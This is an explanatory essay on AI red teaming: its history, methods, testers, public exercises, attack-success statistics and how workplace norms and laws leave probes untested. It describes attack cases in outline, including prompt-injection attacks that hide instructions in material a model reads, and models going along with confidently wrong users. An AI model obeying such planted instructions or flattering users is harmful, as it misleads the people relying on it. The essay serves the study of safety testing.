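# How workplace norms and legal limits narrow what AI red teamers test

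## What AI red teamers do and who employs them

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, to find and fix its weaknesses. A red teamer might ask a chatbot for medical advice in the voice of a worried parent, or try to talk it into insulting someone. Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, noted in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) that every major developer of AI models claimed to do some form of red teaming. The testers may be employees, hired hackers, invited scientists, gig workers or members of the public. What they try determines which failures a company learns about before users encounter them.

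### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" comes from the United States military, which during the Cold War assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in exercises. Red stood for the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy. Computer-security staff later adopted the term for teams that try to break into their own organisation's networks before an attacker does. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions a much older precedent, the Devil's Advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood.

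*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public testing events. It describes two other histories that feed into AI red teaming, those of hacking and content moderation. Governments and the press treated hackers as criminals in the 1980s, but in 1998 the US Senate invited a hacker collective called L0pht to testify about weak security, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders who reported flaws. Through content moderation, the policing of abusive posts on social media, companies learned that a platform can run exactly as its engineers intended and still do harm through what people write on it. With generative AI, the harmful text can come from the company's own model instead of from users.

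The meaning of red teaming widened from breaking into systems to include provoking bad answers. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, which later began looking for offensive and false content as well as security holes. An October 2023 executive order from President Biden defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", and counted harmful or discriminatory outputs among the flaws. President Trump has since revoked the order. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in May 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to disclose their adversarial testing.

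Some security professionals dislike the wider use of the term. One told Singh and colleagues that people in the field say tests for fairness or ethics are "not really red-teaming". The two kinds of testing also differ in substance. An intruder is either inside a network or outside it, but people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Any user of the product might also draw out a harmful answer, and most users mean no harm. Another interviewee said that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users".

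### The work, step by step

Ofcom divides red teaming into planning, running the tests, analysing the results and acting on them. A furniture shop's chatbot can illustrate what each stage involves.

The team first lists the harms it will look for, in what is called a harm taxonomy. The shop's taxonomy might include wrong statements about prices and refunds, disclosure of another customer's details, rudeness, and unsafe advice about assembling a wardrobe. Larger companies base theirs on their own content rules, users' complaints about earlier models, or legislation.

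Testers then write probes, which are test inputs or conversations meant to reveal a failure. Some probes imitate ordinary customers and others imitate people with bad intentions. For the shop, a tester poses as a customer who has had an unopened lamp for forty days and wants a refund. The shop accepts returns for only thirty days, but the chatbot apologises and promises a full refund.

Somebody then has to judge the answer. The false refund promise is easy to judge because it contradicts a written policy, but a curt reply would be harder. Many teams calculate an attack success rate, which is the share of probes that produced the harm. Six false promises in 200 refund probes give a rate of 3 per cent. The rate covers only the probes the team sent, which may look nothing like customers' messages. Some judges use finer grades. The safety company ActiveFence has scored answers on a five-point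 scale that separates refusing a dangerous request from failing to understand it, because a more capable successor might understand.

The tester writes up the result as a finding, which records the probe, the answer, the entry in the taxonomy and, if the tester is thorough, how often the same thing happens when the probe is repeated. Engineers can respond by retraining the model, adding a filter, or changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The team then retests with the lamp and variations on it, and should also check that the chatbot still grants a refund on day twenty. Mistakes of this size can cost money. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for an incorrect claim by its customer-support chatbot, a case that Gillespie and colleagues cite.

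Firms do not always fix the flaws that red teamers find. Experts told Ofcom that firms find it difficult to add safeguards after a test and sometimes skip this step because they are eager to launch. One expert thought a firm would be less likely to act on a flaw that appeared only after more than twenty exchanges, because ordinary users seldom have conversations that long. Some fixes are also partial. In the 2026 system card (the safety document published with a new model) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. The company addressed this mostly through the system prompt of its own chat service and left retraining for future releases.

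Suppose a tenth of the shop's customers write in Polish and none of its testers can. The taxonomy has no entry for language, nobody tests the chatbot in Polish, and it passes its retest. This is a coverage gap, which is a kind of message that real users send but testers rarely or never do.

### Who does the testing, and who owns the results

Companies publish little about the terms on which people test for them. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) write in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that non-disclosure agreements often make the practice opaque. They are well placed to know, because they include the founder of Microsoft's AI red team and the person leading red teaming at OpenAI. Since so little is public, some of what follows about who reads the prompts is inferred from how the work is set up.

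Staff red teamers are salaried and enter their probes into systems their employer controls, where colleagues can presumably read them. The employer also decides what to publish. Gillespie and colleagues observe that these staff have secure jobs but may not be able to refuse an assignment, or to raise a concern publicly without breaching corporate norms or a contract.

Outside firms test what their clients ask them to test. When Snap, the company behind Snapchat, wanted its image features tested, it worked with the agency HackerOne and paid hackers for each flaw they found. Snap told the hackers what to look for, starting with about a hundred descriptions of images that its rules prohibit. In an arrangement like this, the client receives the prompts that worked and normally controls what becomes public.

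Crowdworkers, who take paid tasks through online platforms, write prompts in large numbers. Anthropic hired 324 of them over eight months and collected nearly 40,000 prompts. It paid them $15 to $20 an hour, according to Ofcom. The same workers tried to provoke harmful answers from the model and assessed the answers for harm. Anthropic added the prompts to its dataset, and its researchers wrote up the results.

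Invited experts cost more per hour and work for less time. OpenAI brought in about fifty before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, mostly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the departments that handle abuse on online services. Each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model. Ofcom understood the pay to be roughly $100 an hour, but Gillespie and colleagues describe partnerships of this kind as rewarding experts with prestige, job opportunities and free use of the models "rather than dollars". OpenAI received the experts' work and described the exercise in its own system card.

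A few testers work without an invitation from an AI company. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested six popular chatbots on its own initiative. A group like that chooses its own probes and can publish what it finds, as long as the company doesn't restrict its access.

### DEF CON 2023

The most open exercise of this kind took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it, and eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, supplied models. The organisers' release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (2023), reports that 2,244 people attended and held 17,469 conversations. The participants were volunteers, and each had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many as possible of 21 challenges. A radio report by KQED describes a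 board in the style of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people. Judges reviewed the entries, and the top three won graphics processors donated by Nvidia. The US National Science Foundation supported the event, and SeedAI and its partners sponsored community-college students to attend.

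The DEF CON 31 participants' prompts were shared more widely than an employee's would be. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House, explained that the organisers would give the data to the companies and hoped to open it to approved researchers. *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (OODA Loop, 2024) reprints the summary of the official report, which was written by people from Humane Intelligence, Cohere and Google. The organisers sent that report to their partners, including the companies, for review before publication. The dataset doesn't name the vendor behind each model output, so it shows how the eight models failed as a group without identifying which company's model did what.

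The most useful result concerned ordinary users. Successful strategies were hard to distinguish from normal conversation, and models tended to go along with users who were confidently wrong. ITPro Today, in *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, gives the example of an answer about Qatar's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore", though Qatar is not a significant producer. A crowd of outsiders was needed to gather evidence of this on such a scale. But Humane Intelligence had designed the 21 challenges with the model companies, the White House and civil society groups, so the event did much more to widen the range of testers than to let them choose what to test.

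Later events were designed differently. At DEF CON 2024, the organisers asked participants to find flaws missing from the model card, a public summary of what a model should and should not do, according to a prize-winner's account in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator recruited over 350 people across nine countries to look for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

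### People and software in recent system cards

Much of the probing is now automated. In automated red teaming, an attacker model generates the probes, and often a judge model labels which answers are failures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is a fair example of the mix of automated attackers, human red teamers and outside companies. Attacker models, including one named GPT-Red, wrote a fixed set of probes about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that the model hadn't just learned to resist one familiar attacker. Other automated attackers, derived from OpenAI's internal red-teaming exercises, adjusted their approach over several turns. Human red teamers contributed some of the difficult requests in the safety tests. An outside company, Gray Swan, ran 1,810 selected attacks that place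 hostile instructions in material the model reads during a task. The estimated success rate with 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5 per cent, compared with 27.0 per cent for the previous model.

Anthropic also combines human and automated testing, and sometimes uses only automated tests. Its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a Gray Swan benchmark and an automated audit of the model's behaviour. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, the company describes engaging crowdworkers through data-work platforms for adversarial testing and other tasks, and running most evaluations in-house. For chemical and biological weapons, it ran automated tests but no expert red-teaming sessions, because it judged that the model did not go beyond what its stronger Mythos 5 could already do. Skipping those sessions is sensible if that judgement is right, but it also means that a company rations expert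 attention between models.

Opinions differ on how much of this work should be automated. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed "the increasing automation of the evaluation process" among his concerns about an earlier Anthropic card. Bullwinkel and colleagues (2024) took a milder view, based on the practice of Microsoft's red team. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, they conclude that automation helps to cover more of the risks and that the human element remains crucial.

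### The comparison with content moderation

Gillespie and three colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, treat red teaming as a job and think it is repeating the early history of content moderation. Social media companies first asked their own engineers and other employees to decide which posts were harmful. The working rule, in a phrase the essay borrows from legal scholarship, was "Feel bad? Take it down". Employees recognized some harms easily but missed others, and platforms that started this way often underestimated the harms facing women, racial minorities and sexual minorities. Companies later moved much of the work to contractors, often abroad, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress and sued. Gillespie and colleagues see the same categories of content in red teaming, the same reliance on employees' intuitions and the beginnings of the same outsourcing.

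This is an argument from analogy. The essay presents no new study and uses no internal information from Microsoft, and its authors say it is unclear whether the diversity of a company's staff limits its internal red teaming. The analogy also has a flaw that strengthens their worry. Users supply the material that moderators review, however distasteful the moderators find it, but red teamers have to invent theirs. If nobody thinks of a probe, or nobody is willing or allowed to type it, the results won't show that it was never tried.

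An excluded probe is one that testers could have tried but did not, and four kinds of limit produce them. The first is propriety, people's sense of what is decent to type or show a manager at work. The second is law, which can forbid the test itself. In Britain, making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime, and Ofcom warns that a firm would risk prosecution if it checked directly whether its model would produce any. Third, wellbeing measures, such as letting testers opt out or choose their own topics, spare people distress but can also steer them away from the worst material. Fourth, the makeup of the team matters because testers draw on what they know, so a team with no Polish speakers may approve a chatbot that nobody has tried in Polish.

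## How to tell an excluded probe from a rare failure

Outsiders risk being wrong when they infer an excluded probe from a failure that turns up after release, which is their usual evidence. The testers may have tried the same probe a hundred times without triggering the failure, or they may have found it and reported it to a company that launched anyway.

### Probe space and coverage

The probe space is every input users could plausibly give a system and every conversation they could plausibly have with it. Testers can't test all of it when users can type anything, so they divide it into kinds, such as refund questions or messages in Polish. Coverage is the share of these kinds that testers have sampled well enough to detect failures. The shop's untested Polish messages were a coverage gap.

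Each team has to set its own number for "well enough". Suppose the furniture shop's team sorts customers' messages into 20 kinds and decides to run 100 probes of each. If it reaches 100 probes for 18 kinds, its coverage is 90 per cent. But the other two kinds might make up 30 per cent of customers' messages, or almost none.

Software engineers call the missing information an operational profile. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a paper about self-driving cars, defines this as a probability distribution over a system's inputs, showing how often each should occur in actual operation. Most red teaming is directed testing, which doesn't draw its inputs from that profile as operational testing does.

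In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used records of testing and later use for 214 chatbots that 87 higher-education staff built during a course on AI. Thirty-six of the bots reached students or other users. The builders of those 36 had already tried 91 per cent of the ordinary uses that people later brought to the bots, but only 6 of the 23 adversarial ones, such as fishing for answers or asking the bot to ghostwrite. The study counted a use as tried if it came up at all in the builder's own conversations, so a stricter standard would give lower figures. Bots whose builders tested more did not fail less often, although a sample of 36 could easily be too small to show a modest benefit.

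### Four explanations for a missed failure

When the public finds a failure that testers missed, at least four explanations are possible. One is that the probe was excluded, so testers never sent it. Another is that the failure is rare, and testers who sent the right kind of probe happened to get good answers.

It may also have been a known failure, one that testing found and the company released anyway. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking gave a failure rate of 21 per cent for harassment, on prompts that OpenAI had picked because they had caused trouble before. After release, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. Nobody had overlooked it. (The distance between 21 per cent and 0.06 per cent is also a fair picture of the difference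 between directed and operational testing.)

Finally, the product may have changed after testing, through a new model, a weaker filter or an edited system prompt. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often changed more while a model was in service than from one model to the next. They could not separate the model's own behaviour from the effects of system-prompt updates and other adjustments, and an outsider faces the same difficulty. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, advises readers to treat red-teaming results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions.

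Only an excluded probe is evidence that norms or laws narrowed the tests. Even then, the reason may be who was on the team, a lack of time, or instructions that left the subject out.

### What a given number of tests can find

Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, and a team runs n independent tests drawn from the same mix of conversations. Each test misses the failure with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

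1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the formula gives a team that runs 10,000 tests a 9.5 per cent chance of detecting it. If the public then has 100 million conversations, the failure will occur in about 1,000 of them. Even a competent team would most likely have missed it in testing, although a thousand bad answers look like negligence. The team would have needed about 300,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

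If a kind of conversation makes up 5 per cent of use and goes wrong 2 per cent of the time, but testers never try it, no number of tests elsewhere will find the failure. A hundred tests of that kind of conversation, an afternoon's work, would have about an 87 per cent chance of finding it. In 100 million conversations, this failure would occur about 100,000 times, a hundred times as often as the rare failure.

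*STADS* (2018) describes the partition model of software testing, which fits both cases. Each region of the input space has its own chance of being sampled and its own probability of failing, and the product of the two is the chance that a test finds a failure there. For a test drawn at random from real use, the chance of hitting the neglected kind and seeing it fail is 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000. Ten thousand such tests would include about 500 of the neglected kind, and the chance that all of them missed the failure is below 1 in 20,000. If a company reports that it ran 10,000 realistic tests and never saw this failure, bad luck is a very poor explanation. When testers avoid the subject altogether, the chance of sampling it is zero, so they won't find the failure however many tests they run.

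The formula somewhat overstates how well real teams do, because similar testers send similar probes and their tests are not independent. The line between kinds of probe is also less clear than the arithmetic suggests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them when asked once. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each question, 74 per cent of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

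Another model then reworded the questions, with no attempt at trickery, and the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for a model called Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent under the worst of 25 rewordings. So a team can test a subject honestly and still miss a failure that is common under some users' phrasing.

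### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Researchers have tried to use small test sets to estimate how often rare failures occur, without waiting for one to appear. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Their method relies on the fact that a test can be informative even when the answer is harmless. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 500 attempts will probably look safe if you try it once, but it is much more worrying than one that does so once in a billion.

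Researchers first estimate each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the behavior being tested. They can sample many answers or, for a specific piece of text, use the probabilities that the model assigns to the words in it. They then convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest. The highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so researchers can extend the line to estimate the elicitation probability to expect from the worst query in a much larger set. From 1,000 test queries, for example, they can forecast the worst one in 100,000.

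In tests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Those forecasts are loose, but a conventional test would often have recorded zero. Across a wider range of settings, forecasts of the worst query's risk were too low about a third of the time. The study's simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set, and a model, rather than the public, wrote the queries.

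The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. An excluded kind of probe is like a different lake, which those measurements don't cover. Software engineers have had this problem for decades. Bishop (2002) wrote in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* that a main problem with reliability testing is that each result is specific to one operational profile.

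OpenAI's approach is to make the tests resemble real use. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from a recent deployment, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model wrote the next reply, and another model graded it. Nobody has to think of the probe or type it, so testers can't skip one out of embarrassment.

The researchers also left out business accounts, conversations with attachments, users who had not allowed their data to be used to improve models, and Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history. People plausibly choose Temporary Chats for the subjects they find most awkward. If so, the replay would include few conversations about some of the same subjects that a human team rarely tests.

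Replaying traffic doesn't reliably catch rare failures either. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. By the formula, the chance of catching it is 9.5 per cent, the same as in the first worked case, because the expected number of failures in the sample is again one tenth.

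### When a norm or a law explains the gap

To blame a norm or a law for a coverage gap, one has to show that the probe was cheap and foreseeable, that testers avoided it, and that they would have tried it without the limit. If the probe was expensive or obscure, a lack of money or imagination is enough to explain the gap. A missing probe does not by itself show avoidance, since a team that tested almost nothing has not avoided anything in particular. The last claim is the hardest to support. Good evidence would be a team that sent such probes but stopped when a rule took effect, or a list of planned probes with an entry crossed out and a reason beside it.

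The ethics statement in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a small but unusually well-documented example of an excluded probe. The researchers ran an automated attack on five open models whose licences allowed it and, with permission, on one company's closed model. They asked several other companies for permission to test closed models, received no reply and left those models alone. The tests were foreseeable, the attack software already existed, and the requests show that the researchers wanted to run them. They write that they accepted a narrower set of models "rather than proceed without permission". Missing authorisation excluded whole systems here instead of a kind of question, but the evidence that the tests were excluded is complete.

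A common failure of the educators' chatbots was giving the answer to a student who was supposed to work it out. 92 per cent of these failures happened on bots whose instructions already told them not to give direct answers, so the builders had foreseen the problem. They could have tested for it with one message, but did so on only 2 of the 8 bots where users later tried it. There is no sign in the study that a norm or law stopped them. Xiao and colleagues suggest that teachers testing their own bots naturally play the cooperative student, which seems to fit methodical and careless builders alike.

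Practitioners also neglect tests they consider important. In the interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), only three participants had developed tests with several turns of conversation, although they saw such tests as closer to real use. The paper treats this as a design decision, which can be explained without a taboo.

Testers may also have skipped a subject because their instructions didn't include it. Feffer and colleagues kept the attacking model fixed and varied only its instructions. Changing the area of harm they named shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". But whoever wrote the instructions may have left a subject out because it was awkward, so an investigator should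 ask about their author as well as the testers.

### A hypothetical case with missing records

A hypothetical pharmacy chain launches a chatbot. Three months later, a newspaper reports that the bot has told customers they can safely take Viagra with nitrates, a common type of heart medicine. The combination can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The reporter asked 50 times and got the wrong answer six times. The chain replies that it ran 10,000 tests before launch, without giving further details.

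The reporter's figures make it unlikely that the failure was rare. At a failure rate of 12 per cent, 20 probes would have had a 92 per cent chance of exposing the problem, unless the reporter's wording was unusual. But the figures don't establish that staff were too embarrassed to ask about erections. The reporter tested the chatbot three months after launch, and if the chain had switched models by then, the version its staff tested may have answered correctly. A tester may also have reported the wrong answer, and a manager may have decided to launch anyway.

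Suppose the chain then publishes its test log, which contains no question about Viagra, and the launch version still fails at the same rate. The testing had a coverage gap, but its cause is still unknown. If the testers never asked about any two medicines together, the harm taxonomy probably had no entry for drug interactions, and embarrassment doesn't explain the gap. If they checked interactions for sixty other common medicines and skipped this one, embarrassment or a workplace rule about sexual content is a plausible explanation. A message from a tester asking whether the subject was allowed would considerably strengthen that explanation, as would a second round in which the same people start asking such questions after a manager expressly permits them.

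The newspaper's report and the chain's one sentence alone are not enough to determine the cause. Legal limits will often be easier to establish than social ones, because a lawyer's memo or a licence states in writing what testers may not do, while an employee who decides against typing a question about erections probably doesn't write that down.

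## What staff hesitate to type or report at work

Testers can drop a probe because it feels indecent to type or show at work, even when no rule or instruction forbids it. A tester might think of a message, imagine a manager reading it, and type something else.

Suppose someone testing a general-purpose assistant wonders how it would answer a widower who talks to it every evening and has begun to say he loves it. She might skip this probe out of propriety, because her team would read the love letters she had to write, or out of deference, because her manager has hinted that nobody wants bad news before Friday's launch. She might also skip it out of compliance, because she is working through a list of required harms that has no entry for emotional attachment and stops when she reaches the end. Some employers expect testers only to complete the list.

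The test log would look the same whether a tester held back out of embarrassment, worry about delaying a launch, or deference to a manager, or just worked from a list, but the remedies differ. Letting testers submit prompts anonymously would spare them embarrassment, but a delayed launch would still be unwelcome. A manager who plainly asked for bad news would remove the reason for deference, and a longer list would help testers who try only what is on it.

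### The argument from propriety

The claim that propriety narrows red teaming is mostly an inference. Colleagues can read testers' prompts, and people avoid writing what would embarrass them in front of colleagues. Users write such things in private, so tests will contain too few of them.

There is good evidence that colleagues can read red teamers' prompts. Microsoft's guide for product teams, *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, advises testers to record each input along with a description or screenshot of the output. It recommends a shared spreadsheet because this is often the simplest method and lets red teamers review each other's examples. It also suggests sending stakeholders regular reports with a link to the raw data. If a tester follows this advice, both fellow red teamers and the product's managers may read the prompts.

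A shared spreadsheet could also make people bolder. Microsoft says its purpose is to let testers get ideas from one another. Once somebody has entered an awkward conversation, the rest of the team knows that such entries are acceptable. Testers might also leave an attempt out of the spreadsheet unless it produces a failure worth reporting.

A more serious objection to the premise about embarrassment is that red teamers are paid to transgress. Gillespie and colleagues quote one who proposed a motto for the profession: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." When Anthropic hired crowdworkers to attack its early models, it told them to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the workers generally enjoyed the task. In a team like that, the testers who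 feel awkward are probably those with nothing shocking to show.

This objection seems right for requests about bombs, slurs or fraud, since everyone in the office understands that a tester who writes as a terrorist isn't one. But that understanding may not extend to every role. A tester who writes several convincing paragraphs as a man who is ashamed of his body and has fallen in love with a chatbot may worry that colleagues will wonder whether the details come from his own life.

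Some red teams do ask for roles of this sort. Gillespie and colleagues mention testers who pose as harmless users, such as a person with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice. Microsoft lists psychosocial harms among the vulnerabilities its red team looks for. The subject is therefore not forbidden everywhere, though these examples don't show how often anyone tests it.

It is also only partly true that users write such things in private, because the company running a chatbot can usually store what they type. Most users presumably know this, but they don't work with the people who might read it.

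### Intimate conversations that last for weeks

If propriety does leave a gap in testing, it is therefore more likely to involve intimate requests than shocking ones. The obvious candidates are romance, loneliness and delusion, which are hard to test even when propriety isn't a concern, because the harm may not be visible in a single answer. There is nothing wrong with a chatbot telling a user on the first evening that it enjoyed their talk, but after forty evenings the user may have stopped seeing friends. A user who believes that strangers are sending him coded messages may get only mild agreement each day and be far more certain by the end of the month.

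Testing this properly takes a long time. A tester who spent 20 minutes a day in character for 30 working days would use ten hours on one conversation. The crowdworkers described by Ganguli and colleagues worked in sets of five conversations, typically on five different subjects, and could finish at least two sets an hour. In ten hours they could produce a hundred conversations, most of them no more than four turns long. A manager with a fixed budget and a target for the number of attacks will choose the hundred short conversations, whether or not anyone is embarrassed by the long one.

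If a red team never tests a month-long conversation, that is poor evidence that testers avoid what feels improper at work, because they may have skipped the test for lack of time. Stronger evidence would be a team skipping the ten-minute version, in which a tester writes a short invented history of the friendship, gives it to the model and asks one question.

One company avoided the difficulty by having real users help with its tests. An engineer on its AI therapy product told Ren, Cheon and Li (*Organization Matters*, 2025) that his team offered to talk face to face with users who showed signs of distress and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. Because the users wrote about their own feelings, no employee had to invent the messages. The team also learned that standard psychological questionnaires, which worked well enough elsewhere, often confused or annoyed people when a chatbot administered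 them, a problem its invited psychologists had not foreseen.

### Red teamers in China

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Fifteen were men, and the group's average age was 26. More than half had been doing the work for less than a year. Some tested products inside technology companies, two worked for outside testing firms, and five were university researchers.

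The study's evidence about propriety comes almost entirely from one participant, a 27-year-old woman at an e-commerce company. She said it felt "slightly uncomfortable" when a male colleague presented material from the team's work on detecting pornography, but the atmosphere was "much more normal" when a woman presented the same material.

She also said that men outnumbered women on the team when she joined, but managers gradually replaced the men until women did all the testing for AI-generated pornography. The reasons she gave concerned the men's health. A senior colleague who had resigned told her that looking at the material had affected his sex life, and a manager said that the work could harm men physically. Ren and colleagues add that managers saw women as more "stable" and less likely to quit. Another participant, a male researcher at a university, suggested that generative AI came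 from Western countries and that people there regard women as more comfortable with sexual content.

This is evidence that norms about sex affected who did the testing and who could comfortably present the results. The team kept testing for pornography, so this is not an example of an excluded probe. The discomfort she described arose when people showed the material, and she did not say that anyone had avoided typing a prompt. Coverage could still suffer if a smaller group has to do all the testing, or if presenters leave out the worst examples to spare their audience. Ren and colleagues report neither.

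Their evidence of deference is stronger. The defenders in a security exercise are called the blue team, and in these companies they were often the engineers who had built the system. A red teamer at an outside firm recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win, to avoid "a lot of potential trouble later on". Another red teamer's team made an AI weather-forecasting system generate false disaster reports, which the managers at first thought might be entertaining enough to promote the product on social media. The team also got into the underlying system and paused the weather sensors. The defenders could not fix the weakness, and the managers, by then furious, ordered the attacks to stop.

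In the weather case, the testers clearly wanted to continue, since they had already begun. Their managers stopped them because the findings were inconvenient, not out of concern for decency. The timing of red teaming makes such conflicts likely. Eleven participants said that it started after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes came just before release, when a serious flaw is expensive to fix. Red teamers were also often junior. On one government project, six of them faced seventeen senior engineers.

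The clearest examples of compliance involve keyword lists. An outside expert invited to test a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce any of them. At a social media company, four people divided a similar list, and one said their discussions never went beyond the assigned words. Testers who use these lists check for only one kind of failure, the model saying a forbidden word, and the widower's conversation might not contain any of those words.

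The woman at the e-commerce company said frankly that it aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because regulators were unlikely to single it out. Ren and colleagues call this attitude "organizational mediocracy".

Managers could also narrow the tests by asking for originality. The expert with the keyword list said his manager told testers to use their imaginations and avoid any strategy already documented online, on the assumption that the engineers had fixed it. The team would therefore have missed any documented strategy that still worked.

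The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Participants helped recruit others, which tends to produce a sample of people who know one another. Everyone described their own workplace, and Ren and colleagues had no test logs to compare with the accounts. Both stories about managers protecting the defenders come from outside testing firms, whose income depends on clients. Long official keyword lists may be more typical of China than of countries with fewer rules about political speech. The sample included only two women, and the account of pornography testing is one member's view of one team.

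### How researchers choose their prompts

Much red teaming starts from a published dataset of prompts, so a subject can be left out before testing begins. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* is based on interviews with 22 people in eight countries who had built or reused such datasets. Fifteen were PhD students. The researchers invited 16 people from industry, but only three accepted, so the study describes how academics write prompts much better than how employees do.

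Twelve of the 22 participants had created their own data, and ten had reused an existing dataset. Some of those ten picked theirs because little else was available at the time. Another needed the same prompts as earlier papers for a fair comparison. Those who reused a dataset also adopted its categories of harm and rarely questioned them. One participant concentrated on requests for illegal activity, calling them "most important and most straightforward", and gave less weight to false news about celebrities. He was probably right about the severity, but researchers can also label straightforward harms quickly.

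Participants who built their own datasets also made personal judgements. One participant's team wanted prompts about social stigmas, so they collected stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another participant examined BeaverTails, a popular dataset with more than a hundred labelled harmful actions, and found that most of its sentences reworded the same few. None of the 22 participants had worked with anyone outside computer science specifically on red teaming language models.

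The participants gave many reasons for their choices, including cost, convenience, comparability and professional interest. One said he disliked rewriting prompts because it contributed little technically. Nobody mentioned embarrassment, which weakens the argument that propriety shapes academic datasets. However, people may not volunteer such a reason to an interviewer, and a PhD student working with ready-made prompts rarely has to write anything embarrassing.

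Red teamers who reuse a dataset could also inherit omissions that came from a sense of propriety they don't share. If researchers left sexual or romantic conversations out of an influential dataset because the subject felt awkward, everyone who adopts its categories leaves those conversations out too, and would truthfully say that they followed the standard list.

### What testers ask and what users ask

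If propriety narrows the tests, they should cover fewer intimate subjects than ordinary conversations do. Ganguli and colleagues published Anthropic's crowdworker data, which made an early comparison possible. They took a random sample of 1,000 conversations and asked reviewers to give each one up to two of 20 topic labels. The five most common labels were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying, and bullying. Self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common.

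The figures have several limits. About 50 workers wrote some 80 per cent of the full dataset. A few of them used templates, asking for an insulting word for one group after another, which is a fast way to earn money and inflates the count for offensive language. The instructions asked workers to avoid obvious profanity and to choose subjects within their own tolerance for risk, and either could have reduced the number of sexual conversations. The workers were also anonymous strangers on online platforms, so fear of what colleagues would think is unlikely to explain any scarcity of intimate subjects in their data.

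Records of real use look different. LMSYS-Chat-1M, released in 2023, contains a million conversations from websites where people could try out and compare chatbots. An automatic filter run on these conversations flagged sexual content more often than any other category. WildChat, released in 2024, contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who got free access in exchange for letting researchers collect their chats. Neither is a fair sample of the public, because both probably have too many enthusiasts testing a model's limits and too few people with a private problem, who might prefer a service that doesn't publish their messages. Automatic filters also detect explicit words much more easily than signs of loneliness.

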